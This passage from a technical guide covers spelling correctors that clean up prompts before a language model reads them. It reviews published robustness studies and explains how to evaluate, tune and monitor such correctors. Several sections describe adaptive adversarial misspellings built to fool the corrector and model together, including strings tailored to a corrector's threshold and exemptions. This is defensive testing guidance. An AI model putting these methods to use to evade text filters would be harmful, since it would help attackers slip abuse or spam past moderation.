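The newer corrector did not significantly damage clean text. The two results are compatible because the older program ran on misspelled prompts, and Zhu and colleagues do not report its effect on clean ones. The older program also lacked the newer corrector's stricter detector and its option of leaving a word unchanged. On the BoolQ prompts with swaps, the model's 83 percent was already close to its score on clean text in the main experiment, so correction could add little.

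Typos may also make a detector less reliable on the correct words around them. In "the porblem persists", the typo can make "persists" look improbable. A detector that uses probability may therefore flag more correct words in a misspelled prompt than in a clean one. A test on clean text would miss those extra false corrections. A loss of a few points can also go undetected in a sample of 100 questions.

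### Numbers

Swapping the digits of "48" gives "84", which is also a valid number. A dictionary lookup can't flag the error, the tokenizer doesn't split "84" into unusual fragments, and the surrounding sentence usually makes sense with either value.

Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean GSM8K problem. After letters were swapped, the answer became wrong in 77 percent of cases when the swaps altered a number and in 33 percent when they altered only other words. Whether a number was altered explained the failures better than the share of corrupted tokens or the amount of attention the fragments attracted.

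They also added irrelevant sentences to problems and misspelled either those sentences or the part needed for the answer. Misspelling the needed part lowered scores by 21.0 points, compared with a drop of 2.5 points, which was not significant, for the irrelevant sentences.

Part of the loss in mathematics therefore comes from edits that change the meaning of the problem. If an edit changes 48 apples to 84, a model that calculates with 84 has understood the text correctly, as a person would, but the benchmark marks its answer wrong. Neither a corrector nor a better language model can be expected to undo such an edit.

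Changed numbers don't explain the whole loss. Zhao and colleagues protected digits and number words from typos, and the Qwen models' accuracy in mathematics still fell from about 40 to about 27 percent when typos affected 70 percent of the words. That rate is extreme, but all of this loss came from words that a corrector could in principle restore.

Developers should exempt numbers from dictionary correction, since any replacement would be a guess. Other checks can catch some wrong numbers. If an order lists three items at £20 each and a total of £600, the software can flag the mismatch for the user to correct. It can also request confirmation before a payment or a change of dose.

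### Language models as correctors

A language model can use the whole prompt to choose a correction, which should help with words such as "tiem", but it may also change more than the spelling. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B repair its own BoolQ prompts, accuracy on prompts with keyboard errors fell from 73 to 13 percent because the model changed parts of the passage that the question depended on. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50 percent, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

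With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the corrector, accuracy on BoolQ with keyboard errors rose from 72 to 80 percent, just above the 79 percent for clean text. Correction made no difference on BoolQ with swaps or on GSM8K with either kind of error. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 48 and 49 percent for the two kinds of error, compared with 69 percent for clean text.

Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that a stronger corrector doesn't solve the problem. But the oracle test showed that restoring the original words restores accuracy, so the larger model must have left errors in the GSM8K prompts or introduced new ones. Changed numbers would account for some of these errors. The result includes only the final accuracy, not a count of the words restored, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from changed numbers and how much from poor rewriting.

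Language models have done much better at repairing short instructions. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, misspelled the instruction for a classification task and left the texts to classify unchanged. One instruction asked the model to label the sentiment of a text, with "classify" misspelled as "clahsify". They searched for the edits that hurt performance most and measured the loss as

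drop rate = 1 − (accuracy with the misspelled instruction / accuracy with the clean one)

Averaged over two models and three tasks, the drop rate was 0.077 without a defence and 0.016 when the model first repaired the instruction, guided by a few examples of correct repairs. At these rates, a system with 90 percent accuracy on clean instructions would have about 83 percent accuracy on misspelled ones without repair and about 88.6 percent with it. Repairing clean instructions made a negligible difference. Repeating the repair up to five times, until the instruction stopped changing, lowered the drop rate only to 0.015.

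Instructions are easier to repair than BoolQ passages. They are short, use familiar phrases, and contain few names or facts that a model could change by mistake. A developer can also repair an instruction once, read the result, and use it for thousands of texts. Agrawal and colleagues do not describe searching again for misspellings that defeat the repair, so the low drop rate may not hold against an attacker who can test the whole system.

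Another defence replaced important words with alternatives that made the instruction more probable under a language model. This raised the drop rate to 0.110, higher than with no defence. The method ignored spelling, so it could replace a misspelled word with a common word of a different meaning. Limiting candidates by edit distance would prevent many such replacements.

A model can also restate the problem as part of its answer, which leaves the original wording in the prompt. Zhuo and colleagues tested this on problems with an invisible character inserted after every visible one. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4 percent of the altered GSM8K problems, compared with 94.1 percent of the clean ones. It solved 66.0 percent of the altered problems when the prompt told it to remove the extra characters, and 78.8 percent with one worked example. When the model restated a problem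 correctly, it usually solved it.

A fixed rule could strip these particular characters far more reliably and with far less computation. The result is more useful for misspellings that no fixed rule can correct. If a restatement gets a word wrong, the model still has the original, whereas a corrector placed in front of the model discards it. A builder can get the same benefit from a corrector by sending both the original prompt and the suggested correction, but this lengthens the prompt, and these studies did not test it.

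Simply warning the model about typos is less promising. The warning lowered accuracy in all four of Zhu and colleagues' conditions. Lee and Lee found that, for Korean text, neither a warning nor prior correction with KoGEC reliably improved accuracy, and both sometimes lowered it. Step-by-step reasoning helped, and a version designed for typos kept most of the gain while using fewer tokens.

### Accuracy, delay and cost

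In *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries*, Garg, Tandon and colleagues (2026) compared three correctors for Amazon's music search. They tested the dictionary corrector SymSpell, Anthropic's small language model Claude Haiku and a compact correction model they had trained. Of the 1,618 queries, 28.7 percent were already correct.

| Corrector | Output exactly right | Correct queries left alone | Delay |
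|---|---|---|---|
| SymSpell | 22.2% | 65.1% | Under 1 ms |
| Claude Haiku | 48.3% | 53.5% | About 800 ms |
| Compact trained model | 41.1% | 88.4% | Under 4 ms |

Claude Haiku got more than twice as many queries exactly right as SymSpell, but it also changed almost half of the queries that needed no correction. SymSpell changed about a third of them, and most of its exact matches must have been correct queries that it left alone. SymSpell worked on queries converted to Latin letters, with a limit of two edits. This setup suits typing slips better than wrongly chosen Japanese characters, so SymSpell would probably do better in English.

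When Claude Haiku was wrong, its output was often far from the right answer. It expanded some short queries into what the user might have wanted, such as the full name of the band Mr.Children. As a result, its outputs contained slightly more wrong characters overall than SymSpell's, even though more of its outputs were exactly right. A developer could reject any suggestion that is too many edits from the input, which would block most of these expansions while still letting the model choose between similar words.

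The compact model left far more of the correctly spelled queries unchanged than either alternative. Garg and colleagues trained it on synthetic misspellings of 2.8 million titles and about three million real corrections from search logs. The test queries came from similar sources, which favours their model. Few developers have logs this large, but the result shows that a corrector can use learned patterns without the delay of a general language model. In production, the service also keeps a list of popular queries with verified corrections, so that the model's mistakes don't affect the most common searches.

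The comparison doesn't include prices or the effect on a downstream language model's answers. The cost will depend largely on the amount of text to correct. A language model that rewrites a whole 1,000-token document has to generate roughly 1,000 tokens before the downstream model can start its answer. Returning only the changed words costs less, and it lets ordinary software check each proposed replacement and leave the rest of the document exactly as the user wrote it.

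## Testing a corrector before putting it into use

A test has to compare the same downstream model with and without the corrector. An accuracy of 88 percent with the corrector means little until the builder knows the model's accuracy without it.

The builder needs texts that have known correct answers and resemble the real traffic, including its names, slang and jargon. These should be different texts from those used to choose the dictionary, threshold and fallback. The builder then makes misspelled copies of them. The model's accuracy on the originals is roughly what it would reach on the misspelled copies with a perfect corrector.

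The model reads four versions of the texts, each with and without the corrector:

1. clean text
2. text with natural misspellings
3. text with random synthetic typos
4. text with typos chosen by an attack that queries the corrector and the model together

### What each run adds

Every replacement on clean text is a false correction, so this run measures only the harm the corrector does. The other runs combine the harm with the benefit. If a corrector fixes six answers in a hundred on misspelled text and breaks four, the score shows only a net gain of two points.

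Natural misspellings include errors that a random generator seldom produces, such as "fisikle" for "physical". Sperduti and Moreo observe that researchers usually skip testing on natural misspellings and make synthetic variants of a standard dataset instead. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) built a natural set by collecting errors from records of people's edits and corrections, listing the errors recorded for each word, and inserting them into other sentences. They replaced every word that had a recorded error, which was up to half the words in a text. Measuring the everyday effect would require replacing far fewer words, at the rate found in real traffic. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, people found misspelled sentences less natural as the typo rate rose.

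The source of the typos can change the result considerably. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) compares two versions of a corrector, one trained on realistic typos and one on uniformly random typos. On real search typos, the first got 56.84 percent right and the second 43.70 percent, although both left about 96 percent of correct strings alone. A builder with only a few natural errors should keep them for testing, as *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) did. Test errors should also come from the right keyboard and input method. Mibayashi and Ohshima mention a Chinese benchmark, READIN, that covers slips in phonetic typing and speech recognition mistakes.

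Random synthetic typos are less realistic than natural ones but easier to control. The builder can test 1,000 deletions and 1,000 swaps separately to see which edits the corrector handles badly. A small set of natural typos would not contain enough of each to do this.

Only the last run tests for the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker may find it directly.

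### Making the attack strong enough

The tester has to search for typos that fool the corrector and model together, and repeat the search whenever the builder changes the threshold. Reusing typos that fooled the model alone tests only for an attacker who doesn't know about the corrector. Carlini and colleagues call that test a bare minimum and advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

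The tester can start with a general-purpose attack, but should add misspellings that exploit this particular corrector, such as strings equally distant from two dictionary words, strings that score just below the threshold, and misspellings that fit its exemptions for capitals or protected terms. Even this may not be enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with attacks tailored to each defence.

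Some checks, adapted from the list by Carlini and colleagues, can reveal a weak attack:

- Chosen typos should do more harm than random ones.
- Allowing more edits should lower accuracy.
- Doubling the number of queries should find few new failures. If it finds many, the search stopped too early.
- With several attacks, a text should count as right only if the system answers correctly under all of them. Two attacks that each break 20 texts in 100 may together break 40.

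The test should also reflect the attacker's aim. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and gains nothing from making ordinary mail look like spam, so a test of a spam filter should start from spam that the filter catches.

### Word counts and answer counts

At word level, the builder should record the number of typos caught, right repairs, wrong repairs and false corrections, as well as the total numbers of misspelled and correct words. Without these totals, a reader cannot tell whether a "false correction rate of 20 percent" means a fifth of all replacements or a fifth of all correct words, which would be far worse.

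At task level, the builder records clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and the number of answers that changed in each direction. Here is an invented result for 1,000 texts:

| | Right with corrector | Wrong with corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Right without corrector | 850 | 30 |
| Wrong without corrector | 40 | 80 |

A corrector might raise accuracy from 88 to 89 percent while changing 70 answers, 30 of them for the worse. The builder will usually learn more from reading those 30 texts than from the accuracy figure, especially if many of the errors involve names.

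### Good repairs without better answers

The corrector that Zhu and colleagues built for prompts restored most misspelled words but did not improve the model's answers. This can happen for several reasons.

A text may need several repairs at once. If each repair succeeds independently with a probability of 0.7, a prompt with ten typos is fully repaired in only 2.8 percent of cases (0.7¹⁰). If the answer depends on just three of those words, the chance that all three are right is 34 percent.

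A corrector may also repair words the model could already read and miss the typos that change the model's answer, such as altered numbers. A few false corrections in important places can cancel out the repairs that helped. An attacker widens the gap between the corrector's accuracy and the model's performance, because one surviving misspelling is enough to change the answer. This is partly why the most accurate recogniser in the tests by Pruthi and colleagues was not the most robust.

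To find the cause, the builder can make two more copies of the misspelled texts, one with only the right repairs and one with only the wrong repairs and false corrections. If the right repairs alone don't improve the answers, the model didn't need them, and a better corrector of the same kind won't help. If they do help but the full corrector doesn't, its mistakes are cancelling the gain, and a higher threshold may be worth trying.

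### Weighing the threshold by the share of attacks

A lower threshold usually gives more protection and does more harm to clean text. How to trade one against the other depends on the share of incoming texts that are attacks. If that share is s, overall accuracy is

(1 − s) × clean accuracy + s × accuracy under attack

The figures below are invented. The last two columns apply the formula.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Overall, 1% attacked | Overall, 20% attacked |
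|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 92.0% | 40.0% | 91.48% | 81.6% |
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 52.0% | 91.50% | 83.9% |
| 0.7 | 91.0% | 62.0% | 90.71% | 85.2% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 68.0% | 88.79% | 84.8% |

When 1 percent of texts are attacked, the strictest threshold is best, but it performs about the same as having no corrector. When 20 percent are attacked, the best threshold is 0.7. The lowest threshold gives the highest accuracy on attacked texts, but it is the wrong choice in both cases.

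Few builders know the share of attacks precisely, so it helps to calculate where the choice changes. If a lower threshold loses c points on clean text and gains a points under attack, it is better when

s > c / (a + c)

Going from 0.9 to 0.7 loses 0.9 points on clean texts and gains 10 on attacked ones, so it improves the overall result when more than 0.9/10.9, or 8.3 percent, of texts are attacks. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 loses another 2 points and gains another 6, which improves the overall result only when the share is above 25 percent. A builder who knows only that attacks make up between 10 and 20 percent of texts can therefore choose 0.7.

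Jones and colleagues' tests provide real figures for the same calculation. Adding the typo corrector to BERT lowered accuracy by 8 points on clean text and raised it by 28.7 points under attack, so the corrector improves overall accuracy only if more than about 22 percent of texts are attacks. If a stronger attack cut the gain to 13.4 points, the threshold would rise to 37 percent.

These calculations treat all wrong answers as equally harmful. Suppose instead that missing an attack does ten times as much harm as a wrong answer on a harmless text. An attack share of 1 percent then counts as 0.1/(0.99 + 0.1), or 9.2 percent, and the best threshold in the invented table moves from 0.9 to 0.7. Carlini and colleagues also describe the opposite case, where any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable because attacks are very rare and errors on them do little harm.

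### How many texts the test needs

Both versions of the system answer the same texts, so the comparison should be text by text. Score each text +1 if the corrector turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. The average score is the change in accuracy. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that when gains and losses balance, the variance of this average is p/N, where p is the share of texts whose score is not 0 and N is the number of texts. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is therefore about

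1.96 × √(p/N)

If the corrector changes whether the answer is right on 20 percent of texts, then with 100 texts the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2/100) = 0.088, or about ±9 points. An apparent gain of five points could easily be chance. Rearranging the formula gives the number of texts for a chosen margin m:

N = p × (1.96/m)²

For ±2 points, this is 0.2 × 98², or about 1,900 texts.

| Answers that change | Margin with 100 texts | Texts needed for ±2 points | Texts needed for ±1 point |
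|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±4.4 points | 480 | 1,900 |
| 20% | ±8.8 points | 1,900 | 7,700 |

Detecting a small gain reliably takes more texts than these. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference as a common minimum. By the kind of sample-size calculation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), detecting a true gain of two points at that level takes about 3,900 texts if 20 percent of answers change. The 0.1-point loss of clean accuracy in the threshold table is too small for most tests to detect. Even if the strictest corrector changed only 0.5 percent of answers, estimating the loss to within ±0.1 points would take about 19,000 texts.

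For small samples, the exact form of McNemar's test is safer than the formula. It ignores the texts whose result stayed the same and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly, in either direction. If 20 results changed, that probability is 11.5 percent for 14 gains and 6 losses, which is weak evidence, and 4.1 percent for 15 gains and 5 losses.

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to spelling. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same language model twice with identical settings, 1.3 percent of its answers changed between right and wrong because of tiny rounding differences. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8 percent. A builder should measure this background variation by running the model twice without the corrector, and should keep the hardware and software the same throughout.

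On clean text and the fixed sets of misspellings, the model needs to be run again only on texts that the corrector alters, because its input is otherwise the same. If the corrector alters 30 percent of 1,900 texts, only 570 need a second answer, but all 1,900 still count in N.

### Watching the corrector in use

Before the corrector is put into use, it can run on live traffic for a week or two while the model still reads the original text. This establishes the normal correction rate (the share of words the corrector would replace) as a baseline for judging later changes.

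The correction rate can rise because of an attack, or because users are mentioning a new film, drug or product whose name is not in the dictionary. The log of replacements usually shows which. If hundreds of users type "Venmo" and the corrector changes it to "venom" each time, the dictionary needs a new entry. An account that sends forty different misspellings of the same insult is probably looking for one that gets through.

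Complaints need sorting by the word involved and, where users have volunteered it, by language or dialect. Ten complaints about unrelated words may be ordinary error, while ten about names from one community point to a gap in the dictionary. A lack of complaints is poor evidence that the corrector is working well, because most users never see the corrected copy. A weekly check of 200 random replacements and a fixed list of names and dialect words will catch errors that nobody reports.

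The system should store the original text beside the corrected one, with each replacement, its score and the dictionary version. Without the original, nobody can undo a false correction or tell whether a complaint is justified. The builder can also run the stored originals through a new version of the corrector before releasing it. Since the originals may contain private information, they need an expiry date and limits on who can read them.

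If the system keeps both the original and the corrected text, it can also compare the model's answers to them, though this requires a second run for each text that the corrector altered. Counting disagreements requires no labels, and a reviewer can concentrate on those cases. For open-ended answers, the system should compare the decision or the final figure, since the wording may differ anyway.

If the model gives different answers for the original and corrected texts, the right response depends on the use. On a medical form, the writer can be asked which word they meant. A moderation filter can hold a post if the model classes either version as abusive. An attacker must then fool the model on both versions, but harmless posts are also more likely to be held. The model may also give the same wrong answer for both versions, so the reviewer's sample should include some texts on which the answers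 matched.
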